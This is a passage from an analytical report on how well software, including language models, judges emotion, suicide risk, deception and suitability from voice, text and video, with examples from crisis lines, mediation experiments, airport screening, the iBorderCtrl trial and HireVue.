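| Age or sex | Deeper or older voices as a sign of health | A good average hides missed cases among men and older people |
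| Illness | Hoarseness, breathlessness or slow speech from another cause | A test on healthy volunteers understates false alarms |
| Medication | Drowsy speech, if more of the depressed participants take sedating drugs | The score is too high, and untreated people are harder to detect |
| Microphone or room | The sound of the clinic, if patients record there and healthy volunteers record at home | The score is too high and falls when everyone uses the same equipment |
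| Telephone compression | Details of the voice that a phone line removes or alters | A score from clear recordings overstates accuracy on calls |

Few studies measure these effects one at a time. Mazur and colleagues converted all their recordings to a standard format, which reduces differences between devices but can't restore sound that a microphone failed to capture. They did not record other illnesses, so their data can't show how often a voice disorder caused a false alarm. A traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which leaves out the fundamental frequency of most voices. Software can estimate pitch from the higher frequencies that remain, but finer measurements of voice quality may change.

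Most studies also compare different people at a single point in time. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of the evidence, along with a shortage of patients who don't speak English. With one recording per person, software can't distinguish a woman whose speech has slowed from one who has always spoken slowly. Repeated recordings would help with a therapist's regular clients, but a crisis line has no earlier recordings of a first-time caller.

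A buyer can ask for two checks that don't require access to the software's code. The first is to shuffle the labels at random and run the whole procedure again, as Wiley and colleagues did. The AUC should then fall to about 0.5, and a higher figure suggests that information about the answers has leaked into the training. The second is to test the finished system, with the callers' consent, on recordings from the service's own phone line of people whose voices the developer has never had.

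## What written words and transcripts can support

Software that reads only text isn't affected by a bad microphone or a phone line. It can also go through a year of messages in seconds, and no counsellor has time to read that many. It generally falls outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition, which requires biometric data. But it has to assess people without the tone of voice, facial expressions and posture that a person in the room would notice.

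### What a transcript loses and keeps

A transcript keeps the words but usually drops tone, timing, silences, gestures and overlapping speech. Suppose a mediator asks a mother whether the children can spend Christmas with their father, and she answers, "Sure, whatever he wants." Adding even one of those missing details to the record can change how her answer reads.

| What the record includes | A likely reading | What the mediator might do next |
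|---|---|---|
| The words alone | She agrees | Add it to the draft agreement |
| Six seconds of silence before the words | She has doubts, or is checking dates in her head | Ask what she was thinking about |
| A laugh from both parents after the words | They share a joke, and this point is easy for them | Move on |
| The father talking over the start of her answer | She has given up arguing | Speak to her alone |

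None of these readings is certain. A frozen video call can also produce six seconds of silence, and people laugh when they are embarrassed. The bare transcript doesn't show that anything is missing, so software that drafts the agreement from it would record her consent.

Someone can add pauses and laughs back to a transcript as written notes, as Chiba and colleagues did with hotline calls, so long as the notes only describe the sound. Giving a model the recording may not solve the problem, because models that accept sound still rely too heavily on the words, as *EmoS* (2026) also found.

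Words alone can still support many conclusions. If a texter writes that she has pills beside her, people can take it seriously without hearing her voice. A transcript also shows what people talked about, what happened earlier and how their wording changed. A husband who wrote "our house" in March may write "her house" in June, and software can find that change in hundreds of emails far faster than a mediator could. Anyone can check that the wording changed, but someone has to ask him whether he has accepted losing the house.

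Typed messages differ from transcripts because they were never spoken, so no vocal cues have been lost. The writer has had time to choose and delete words, so a message may be more guarded than speech. A chat service can also record when each message arrived, but a ten-minute gap may mean that the writer was in despair or that they were answering the door.

### Written tests of emotional understanding

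Language models do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models (%) | People (%) |
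|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78 | 52 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | 78 | 60 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions that fit a detailed description | 85 | 67 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Helpful ways to think about one's own emotion at work | 86 | 56 |
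| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | A response to someone else's emotion at work | 75 | 45 |

The human averages come mostly from students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the same tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 other adults, they averaged 62%, still well below the models' scores. The questions for the first two tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. But the models did best on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers tested the models in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

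In one test question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose which emotion Alfonso most likely feels: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the sensible answer. A counsellor talking to a real person in Alfonso's position would find it harder to judge what that person felt.

The test writer has already picked out the facts that matter and stated them truthfully. Some of the longer descriptions include nonverbal cues, such as a faster heartbeat and closed eyes at a concert. In a conversation, the counsellor has to notice such things, and Alfonso may not mention the supervisor at all. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test has a part on recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues, but the study did not use it.

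The question is also about what people in Alfonso's position usually feel. Its answer comes from a theory about which situations produce which emotions, and the answers to the other tests come from theory or experts. The real Alfonso might be frightened because he knows who is next in line for the job. A model that predicts the usual emotion would then be confidently wrong about him, and only he could correct it.

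Finally, a counsellor's reply affects what the client says next, and a poor one can end the conversation, but a test answer has no such effect. The scores are good evidence that models know a lot about emotions, which is useful for suggesting replies or training new staff, but they are weak evidence that a model can tell what a particular client feels.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, harder test. Experts wrote its 480 items in both Chinese and English, and some are about emotions that a person doesn't show openly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models, of nine tested, with the highest overall accuracy.

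| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotions | 59.7 | 67.3 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| Hidden emotions | 38.3 | 57.2 | 31.9 | 57.6 |
| Severity of a crisis | 72.2 | 77.2 | 64.4 | 72.8 |

No model scored above 38.3% on hidden emotions in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying how to improve it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the colleague as feeling wronged, but the experts' answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. A mediator could defend either reading, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the experts. But Lv and colleagues found that models mistook restrained resistance for hurt in both languages, and that the pattern held across models. In a mediation, that mistake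 could lead someone to comfort a party who wants a response to their argument.

Recognizing an emotion also didn't guarantee a good reply. GPT-5 was the second most accurate model at recognizing emotions in each language, but in head-to-head comparisons of the models' conversations it came eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. It tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then list possible solutions.

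### Language models as mediators

Several experiments have tested language models as mediators in a role-played dispute. A buyer says an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue by typed message over the refund, the reviews and an apology, and either can walk away.

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports two studies. In the first, GPT-4 read 1,782 finished disputes one exchange at a time and scored from 1 to 10 how badly each needed a mediator. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that were settled, and were higher when participants reported more frustration. Links to outcomes and participants' own reports are better evidence than agreement with observers, but the averages include the last few exchanges,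 when anyone could see that the talks were failing.

The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a novice human, without saying which was which. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's. The disputants never received either message, so the raters were judging which one sounded more helpful.

For the second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes. The researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards when it would have stepped in, and measured the difference in timing:

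distance = Σᵢ |Σⱼ≤ᵢ (Xⱼ − Yⱼ)|

Xⱼ is 1 if the novice stepped in after message *j* and 0 if not, and Yⱼ is the same for the model. If the novice stepped in once, after message 5, and the model would have stepped in once, after message 7, the distance is 2. In the half of disputes where the timing was more similar, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half.

That doesn't show that the model's timing was better. In a calm dispute, neither the novice nor the model has much reason to step in, so their timing will match, and the dispute will probably be settled anyway. The researchers also found fewer failures when the novice and the model gave the same kind of reason for stepping in. This result is less open to the same objection because they left out disputes in which the novice stayed silent, but it is still only a correlation.

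In a later experiment, Hale and Gratch (2026, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*) recruited 164 people to play the seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. Some had GPT-5 as a mediator, some had a novice human, and the rest had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47.3% |
| Nobody | 59 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% |

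Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). There was some evidence that GPT-5 helped the two sides find better deals when they wanted different things. Hale and Gratch measured the room for such deals from the points that each side assigned to the four issues:

potential = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

Here b and s are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. The buyer always gave 57 of 100 points to the refund and 14 to keeping the bad review. A seller who cared only about removing that review would give a potential of about 0.77, because the two could trade the review for the refund. A seller with the average preferences in the study would give only about 0.08, because both sides would care most about the refund. When the potential was high, sellers scored more points with GPT-5 than with a human mediator. The corresponding difference for both sides together narrowly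 missed significance (p = 0.056). GPT-5 also suggested a trade in 38% of its chances to speak, compared with 7% for the novices.

The finding about emotion is less secure. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 before GPT-5 stepped in to 0.18 afterwards, and did not fall significantly with human mediators. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions from the text. Across 50 messages, its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The measure of negative emotion added all three, so two of its three parts had almost no relation to people's ratings. A seller may also write more politely after a mediator's message while still being just as angry.

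The system told both GPT-5 and the human novices what each side wanted most, so the comparison was fair, but professional mediators usually have to draw this information out of people. The study included no professional mediators. Participants also had less to lose than a couple dividing a home, and they could not hear each other. Hale (2025), in *Are AI Negotiators Effective?*, asks whether AI can detect hesitation or old grievances, but a typed argument between strangers about a jersey contains little of either. A mediation service could reasonably let a model suggest trades to a human mediator, but it has no good reason yet to rely on the model's account of how angry someone is.

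### Suicide and crisis risk

People at crisis services already assess risk from text. *Text Psychometrics* describes the procedure at Crisis Text Line, where counsellors ask, in order, about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means, and intent to act within 48 hours. If the risk seems high, the counsellor brings in a supervisor, who may contact emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and attempts to calm the situation or agree on a safety plan fail.

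The researchers suggest that software could alert the supervisor sooner or give a second opinion. Their test set had 2,152 conversations with suicidal desire but no plan, means or timeframe, and 206 that led to an emergency intervention. It left out the cases in between, such as a texter who has a plan but agrees to put the pills out of reach. Those cases are the hardest to sort, so a model's accuracy on this test would probably overstate its accuracy on a real queue.

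Supportiv runs anonymous group chats with a trained moderator in each one, while software checks the messages for suicidal thoughts. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, analyzed 169,181 chats from 2024. The software caught 87.5% of cases and missed 1,799. It also raised 14,735 false alarms, so only 46.1% of its flags were correct. It was faster than the moderators in 81% of the cases where someone was actively suicidal.

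The true number of missed cases may be higher, because anyone overlooked by both the software and the moderator was not counted as missed. The study treated the moderator's judgment as correct, but the moderators had seen the software's flags. If a moderator agreed because of a flag, the flag still counted as a success. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini check the classifications, and it rarely disagreed with the moderators, but it was reading the same words. All the researchers were current or former Supportiv employees.

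In a chatbot conversation, there may be no person to notice what a safety classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A second model reread the sessions, and clinicians reviewed those that it flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 sessions. The chatbot had still given the user crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

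The clinicians agreed with each other far more than with the second model. Two psychologists gave the same answer in 332 of 343 sessions. But of the 68 sessions from December 2025 that only the second model had flagged, they confirmed 35 and rejected 33. Two pieces of software had already disagreed on these sessions, so the clinicians would probably have confirmed a larger share of ordinary flags.

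Clinicians could not find cases that both pieces of software had missed, so the researchers also had them review 600 sessions chosen at random. If reviewers find no failures in *n* random sessions, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 600 sessions, this is 0.5%. That is a share of all sessions, and most users never mention suicide. In 10,000 sessions, it would allow for up to 50 people at risk who got no crisis resources. The software and clinicians together found at most 191 sessions with suicidal thoughts or self-injury among the 10,000 from December. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the people at risk a system misses, since a share of all conversations will almost always look small.

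Models also tend to raise false alarms when someone mentions both good and bad things. In the tests by Lv and colleagues, several models gave an elevated risk rating to a user who complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a vacation. The models had the most trouble telling apart the middle three of five severity levels, where a crisis line most needs help deciding whom to answer first.

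### Who reviews a flag and what follows

A correct flag helps only if someone can reach the person. The services differ a great deal in how they try to do that.

| Service | Who judges the risk | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | The counsellor, then a supervisor | During the conversation | A safety plan, or a call to emergency services |
| Supportiv | The moderator already in the chat | 71 seconds after an alert, on average | A direct question, then a screen of crisis contacts if the user says yes or can't confirm being safe |
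| Sona, a mental health chatbot | A clinician who has not been in the conversation | First attempt at contact after 11.5 minutes, on average | An assessment by phone, a safety plan and, in an emergency, a welfare check |

At Supportiv, a false alarm only means that a moderator asks one awkward question, so the service can reasonably accept more false alarms than correct ones, as long as moderators keep asking after hearing "no" many times.

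Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested a procedure for detecting suicide risk and alerting clinicians when people use the chatbot Sona. In the second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms completed a questionnaire that asked about thoughts of death or self-harm. Claude Opus 4.7 also read the transcript after each conversation with the chatbot and alerted clinicians to signs of danger. Over 30 days, 172 people set off 284 alerts. Clinicians always made their first attempt to contact the person within an hour, but they reached only 73 of the 172. They sent crisis resources to those who didn't answer and called up to three more times over the next three days.

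The clinicians therefore could no longer reach most people in this study by the time anyone called. This may be partly because the model read the transcript only after the conversation ended. A service could have a clinician join the chat while the user is still there, as Supportiv's moderators can.

Only 50 of the 284 alerts came from conversations. The questionnaire asked everyone the same direct question, while many users may never have raised the subject with the chatbot, so these counts don't fairly compare asking with inferring. They still suggest that a service shouldn't replace a direct question with software that looks for hints.

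### Writing that software may misread

People in distress often avoid saying so directly. Shukla and colleagues note that they use slang, jokes and metaphors, and give this as a reason for having moderators check the software. The low scores on hidden emotions support that concern. Sona's designers had the chatbot ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions, appeared together. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because the signs only prompt a question and what happens next depends on the user's answer.

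Irony is hard to recognize because the words state the opposite of what the writer means. "Great, my life is perfect" could come from someone who has just been promoted or just been evicted. Earlier messages can help if they mention the eviction. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models did poorly on sarcastic lines even when they had the recording. Readers can also make the opposite error, as when Haight's crisis counsellor took a literal answer for a sign of danger.

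A sentence that looks familiar can mean something different in another dialect. In African American English, "she be crying" means that she cries often, not that she is crying now. Software that treats it as standard English with a word missing could mistake a long-standing crisis for a sudden one. The results above aren't broken down by dialect, so they can't show how often this happens. To find out, a service could have speakers of its clients' dialects label a sample of messages.

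The evidence on second-language writers is also indirect. Schlegel and colleagues recruited only native English speakers when they collected new human scores. In tests by Lv and colleagues, all nine models did worse on hidden-emotion items in English than on the same items in Chinese. Some of the situations may rely on Chinese customs that the English wording doesn't convey. A model might misread a Chinese speaker who writes to an English-language crisis line for the same reason, though the study did not test this. Such writers may also choose a stronger or weaker word than they intend because they don't know a better one, and the counsellor can ask what they meant.

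Concealment is the hardest case because the text contains little or nothing to detect. A Supportiv user who talks about suicide but denies currently wanting to die goes into the lower-risk group, even if the denial is false. Sona told users in advance that worrying answers would lead to a phone call. That warning is necessary to be honest with users, but it gives anyone who dreads the call a reason to answer "not at all."

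Researchers can study concealment by simulating users whose risk is known from the start. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten profiles for simulated users, each with a level of suicide risk and a low, moderate or high willingness to disclose it. Six clinicians and a language model then rated how chatbots handled the conversations. A buyer can ask for separate results on high-risk users who disclose little. Real transcripts can't provide these results when nobody knows who was hiding something. But how a simulated user hides risk depends on the written profile and the model simulating the user, and real people may hide it better.

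## Judging lies, intentions and character

A caller to a crisis line may hide her plans from the counsellor. Border guards, detectives and employers also meet people with something to hide, and vendors have offered them software to detect it. But recognizing an emotion isn't enough to detect deception. A traveler whom the software correctly identifies as afraid may be smuggling drugs, or he may be afraid of flying, of uniforms or of missing his father's funeral. Measuring his fear more accurately wouldn't reveal its cause.

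MIT Technology Review describes a man named Mervilus who was accused of robbery and offered to take a polygraph test, which records signs of stress such as pulse and breathing. His mother died in the days before the test, and he was distraught when the police attached the device. He failed, the police refused him a second test, and a jury convicted him. The lieutenant who ran the test told the court he had never seen anyone show signs of deception and later prove truthful. But he would rarely have learned of such a mistake, since a failed test helps to convict the person who took it.

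A lie at least concerns an existing fact, such as whether a suitcase contains drugs. An intention is harder to judge because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet, and the person may change their mind. Character is harder still, because a trait like conscientiousness is a pattern in what someone does over years, and no moment in a twenty-minute interview can show it.

### How well people detect lies

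Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled research in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, recognizing 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. The average depends on how many of the statements are lies. If *L* is that share and the two rates stay the same:

accuracy = 0.47*L* + 0.61(1 − *L*)

People judge 54% of statements correctly when half are lies. If only one statement in ten is a lie, accuracy rises to about 60%, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Only 12% of the statements people called lies would actually be lies. Most experiments use an even split, and people tend to assume that others are honest, so *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to this problem.

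Professional experience doesn't seem to help. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a meta-analysis in which people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else.

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong cues or because there are few good ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. The second explanation matters more for software, because a better camera can't detect cues that don't exist. According to *I Told You So!*, a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues found that nearly 75% were unrelated to lying and most of the others were only weakly related.

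Even the weak links between cues and lying may be exaggerated. *Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show that small studies and a preference for publishing positive results could have greatly inflated these links. The most worrying result, summarized in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, is that with only a slight publication bias, the existing research looks just as it would if people could not detect lies from any cue.

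Defenders of nonverbal lie detection object that much of this research examined cues one at a time, and that people with a lot to lose may give more away. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes how psychologist Leanne ten Brinke tested a combination of cues on televised appeals for missing relatives, some of them made by people who had murdered the relative. In 2012, a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language together identified the truthful appeals with 90% accuracy. When she recently tried the same cues on new cases, they did no better than chance.

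High stakes also affect honest people. An innocent suspect badly wants to be believed, and Bond and DePaulo found that people motivated to be believed look more deceptive.

There is a better case for analyzing what people say. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* points out that the 158-cue meta-analysis drew almost entirely on studies from 1970 to 1997, so sceptics who rely on it overlook dozens of studies of verbal content. That objection is fair, but it supports analyzing accounts of events, not faces. Even so, *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* puts the theoretical limit on accuracy for combined cues at 70%, and Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that cues can settle whether a specific statement is true. A mediator who suspects that a husband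 is hiding savings will learn more from his bank statements than from his face or his words.

### Lie detection from face, voice and text

Software might still find patterns that people miss. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying language models and other systems on two collections of video. One has 121 clips from real trials, and the other has 320 clips of people told to lie or tell the truth about someone they liked or disliked. Both are split almost evenly between lies and truths, so guessing would be right about half the time.

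| System and what it received | Trial clips (% correct) | Instructed lies (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript and some labeled examples | 79.6 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and transcript | 64.5 | 50.3 |
| MERaLiON, an audio language model, sound only | 66.9 | 49.1 |
| Small language model trained on the collection, transcript | 76.3 | 67.9 |
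| Neural network trained on the collection, video only | 82.1 | 54.1 |
| The same network, with video, sound and transcript | 83.5 | 60.4 |

The general-purpose models performed close to chance on the instructed lies. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's scores match those of a model that gives the same answer for every video. The best system in the table for these clips used only the words.

The trial results are much better but less trustworthy than they seem. Nobody knew independently who had lied in court, so the labels came mostly from trial outcomes, with a guilty verdict counted as deception and an acquittal or exoneration as truth. Had Mervilus's testimony been in the collection, it would have been labeled a lie because a jury that had heard about his polygraph convicted him. A model that predicts these labels well may have learned what gets people convicted. The video-only network was right 82% of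 the time on the trials and 54% on the instructed lies, so it may also have learned features of the courtrooms, cameras or defendants.

The trial collection is also too small to rank systems. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8% accuracy on it, compared with 86.7% for its closest rival, a difference of little more than one clip. In a harder test, the researchers trained the system on two collections and tested it on a third, and its accuracy averaged 60.1%.

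Other attempts at this harder test have given similar results. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025), an entry in a 2025 competition, reached 63.4% in the first stage and 60.4% in the second, and presented this as the state of the art. The organizers set up the competition, described in *SVC 2025* (2025), because systems trained in a laboratory may fail elsewhere. *SVC 2026* (2026), on the next year's competition, still calls this a key challenge.

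The 60% for software and the 54% for unaided people come from different recordings, so the small gap doesn't show that software does better. A buyer should also check how many of the test clips are lies. In *Box of Lies*, a collection taken from a game show, 862 of 1,049 clips are deceptive (*DeceptionX*, 2026), so software that labelled every clip as deceptive would be right 82% of the time.

Language models have improved since GPT-4o, and a newer one may be better at finding contradictions in a transcript, but instructed lies would still differ from real ones. The volunteers didn't choose to lie, and little happened to them if they failed. Real cases have higher stakes but usually lack independent evidence of who lied, so researchers seldom have both realistic lies and reliable labels.

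### Behavior detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million between 2007 and 2012 on Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a program that used people, not software, to look for passengers with bad intentions. By 2012, SPOT had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

TSA trained the officers to recognize 94 signs, mainly of stress, fear and deception. They observed the average passenger for less than 30 seconds and added up points for the signs they noticed. Passengers who reached a set total were searched while officers chatted with them and watched for more signs. If the total rose high enough, or the search turned up something such as a forged document, the officers called the police.

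GAO examined two years of records from 49 airports. Officers had referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of everyone referred. The reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. None of these is evidence of an intention to attack an aircraft, which the program was meant to detect. TSA said that other agencies rarely told it how their investigations ended, so it didn't know whether any referral had led to a terrorist. The arrest figures also couldn't show how many dangerous passengers the officers had missed.

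A study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, looked more favorable to SPOT, but its comparison was unfair. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on what counted as high risk. However, officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. At one airport, the selection wasn't truly random, because officers called out whatever number came to mind. Officers also called the police at the same point total for both groups, even though passengers picked for their behavior began the search with points against them and the others had few or none. This difference alone would have led to more police calls, and therefore more arrests, in the SPOT group.

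The officers also disagreed about whom to refer. Over the two years, individual officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours worked. Twenty-one of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said people could interpret some of the signs differently.

GAO also cites a small study of a similar program abroad. Passengers picked for their behavior were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the initial difference came more from profiling than from observing behavior.

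The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the program's funding and called GAO's analysis misleading. It had some support from the commissioned study, which linked 14 of 41 signs to at least one of the outcomes it counted, and from GAO's own analysis, which linked 18. GAO did not accept these results as proof because both analyses used an unreliable database. For example, the database had room for only eight behaviors per passenger.

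Having a person make the judgment did not protect passengers in this case. The officers used a checklist that nobody had shown to work, and their supervisors had no reliable way to tell which judgments were wrong.

### The iBorderCtrl trial

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project to develop automated checks for non-EU travelers crossing its land borders. The project included a lie detector. Travelers would register online and answer questions from an animated border guard while software analyzed their faces. Human guards would see the resulting risk scores.

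O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe an early test with 32 people. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary items and answered 13 questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity and an imaginary relative, and a researcher hid something in their suitcase, such as soap powder posing as drugs or a test tube posing as a biological weapon. The software tracked 38 features of the eyes and face, such as whether an eye was half closed, and gave each second of video a score from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). Its score for a question was the average over the *n* usable seconds of the answer:

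*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

An average above about 0.05 counted as a lie and one below about −0.05 as the truth. Anything in between was unknown.

The software classified about 97% of the video correctly when it had trained on other seconds from the same interviews. As with the voice recordings of depressed patients, software can do well on that test by recognizing people. When the researchers tested it on pairs of people it had never seen, accuracy fell to 76% for truth-tellers and 74% for liars. Those averages come from nine pairs, and the individual results varied widely. Accuracy was 100% in eight of the 18 results but 50% or less in five, including 10% for one liar.

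Even the 75% may not have come from detecting lies. Eight of the questions concerned the traveler's identity or the friend or relative who could vouch for them. The liars had just learned their answers, while the truth-tellers had known theirs for years, so the software may have responded to the effort of remembering. A smuggler traveling on his own passport would answer those eight questions truthfully. The groups were also unbalanced by sex. Of the 10 women, 7 were liars, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so guessing that every woman was lying and every man was honest would have been right 59% of the time. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and called for more data.

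The project did not settle the question in public. The Intercept (2019) reported that people who asked for its documents received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) had to base their critique of the design on public information. According to Airport Technology, when a member of the European Parliament demanded the trial results, the European Commission replied that this was a research project that had never included plans to deploy a working system. That answers the charge that the EU had installed a lie detector at its borders, but it does not justify withholding the accuracy figures. Minkin and Brandner argue in *Borderline decisions?* that the case for using such a system is inadequate.

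If 10 out of 10,000 travelers were smuggling, software that correctly classified 75% of smugglers and 75% of honest travelers would flag seven or eight smugglers and about 2,500 honest travelers.

### Automated interview scores

HireVue, a US company, sells employers software that scores job applicants' recorded answers. According to the privacy group EPIC (2021), the company claimed to measure qualities such as "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the software was unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

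About a year later, in January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that the company dropped the feature in March 2020, after internal research found that it no longer added much to what the software could learn from applicants' language. The company did not present this as an admission that the feature had been unfair. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) noted that the software still used intonation and behavior.

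HireVue (2021) also cited an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Engler (2021) thought the company seemed more interested in favorable press than in examining itself. Even a flawless fairness audit would not show whether the assessments predict who will do the job well, which is the employer's main question. Choosing applicants by lottery, for example, would treat every group equally but would not predict job performance.

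What a score predicts depends on the labels the developer used, as with hotline calls.

| Training label | What a high score predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviewers' ratings | Those interviewers would have liked her | The software copies their preferences |
| Strangers' ratings of recordings | She comes across as careful or friendly | Her looks and accent may have influenced the raters |
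| A personality questionnaire | She would describe herself that way | Applicants can guess which answers help |
| A supervisor's rating after a year | A supervisor would rate her well | Only people who got the job have a rating |

Only the last of these comes close to job performance. A vendor that has such ratings should report the correlation, *r*, between its scores and later performance. If both follow bell curves, the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants will also perform better is:

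*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* at 0, this is no better than chance. An *r* of 0.3 gives 60% accuracy, and 0.5 gives 67%. Being right 60% of the time may help a company that hires hundreds of people a year, but it's a weak reason to tell one applicant that she is unsuitable. The vendor should also calculate *r* for people the software wasn't trained on, such as a new employer's staff.

A disability or an accent can lower an applicant's score without affecting their ability to do the job. A stammer adds pauses, which speech-analysis software may interpret as hesitation. An autistic applicant may look away from the camera. If a program transcribes an accented answer incorrectly, the software scores words the applicant never said. Removing facial analysis helps people whose faces move unusually, but not people who stammer.

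Employers can test for some of these effects before they buy. The same volunteers could give the same answers with and without glasses, in front of a bookshelf and a blank wall, and through a good and a bad microphone. Their fitness for the job has not changed, so any consistent difference in score is an error. The employer can judge its size by counting how many volunteers cross the cut-off in either direction. Testing for accent needs different speakers reading the same script, and testing for disability needs disabled people to take part.

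HireVue's announcement describes one company's product in 2021, so an employer can't infer from it what a vendor is selling in 2026. Anyone with access to a vision-language model can now ask it whether an applicant seems reliable. The employer therefore needs a current list of everything the software analyzes, and in the EU must check that list against the ban on emotion recognition at work.

### A fair comparison with people

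Developers can reasonably reply that the people they hope to assist or replace are also bad at these judgments. O'Shea and colleagues argue that human observers get tired and disagree with each other, so automation is preferable. Bond and DePaulo's figures and the SPOT records support the first half of that argument. Unaided interviewers can be just as inconsistent, and an applicant they reject on a hunch may never learn why. Software at least applies the same rule to everyone, and an auditor can run it again.

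But poor human judgment doesn't show that the software is any better. O'Shea and colleagues also tried to address the lack of reliable cues, with software that learns from combinations of many small movements instead of looking for a single sign of lying. That might work, but 38 features can be combined in so many ways that, with only 32 people, some combinations will separate liars from truth-tellers by luck. Even ten Brinke's four cues, which came from established theories of deception, failed on new cases.

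The comparison should also include methods that don't involve reading people. An airport can X-ray a bag and check a passport. An employer can have applicants do a sample of the work, or ask them all the same job-related questions and score the answers against a written guide. If these methods do as well as the software, the employer gains nothing from inferring anyone's character.

A border agency could test how well the software works by randomly assigning each traveler to one of four selection methods: officers working as usual, software alone, officers who see the software's score, or a lottery. Each method would pick the same proportion of travelers for a search. The searchers wouldn't know which method had picked each traveler, and would also search a random sample of the travelers not picked to estimate how many smugglers each method missed. Smuggling is rare, so the trial would have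 to be very large. A smaller trial could use volunteers carrying harmless packages, but their lies would again be staged.

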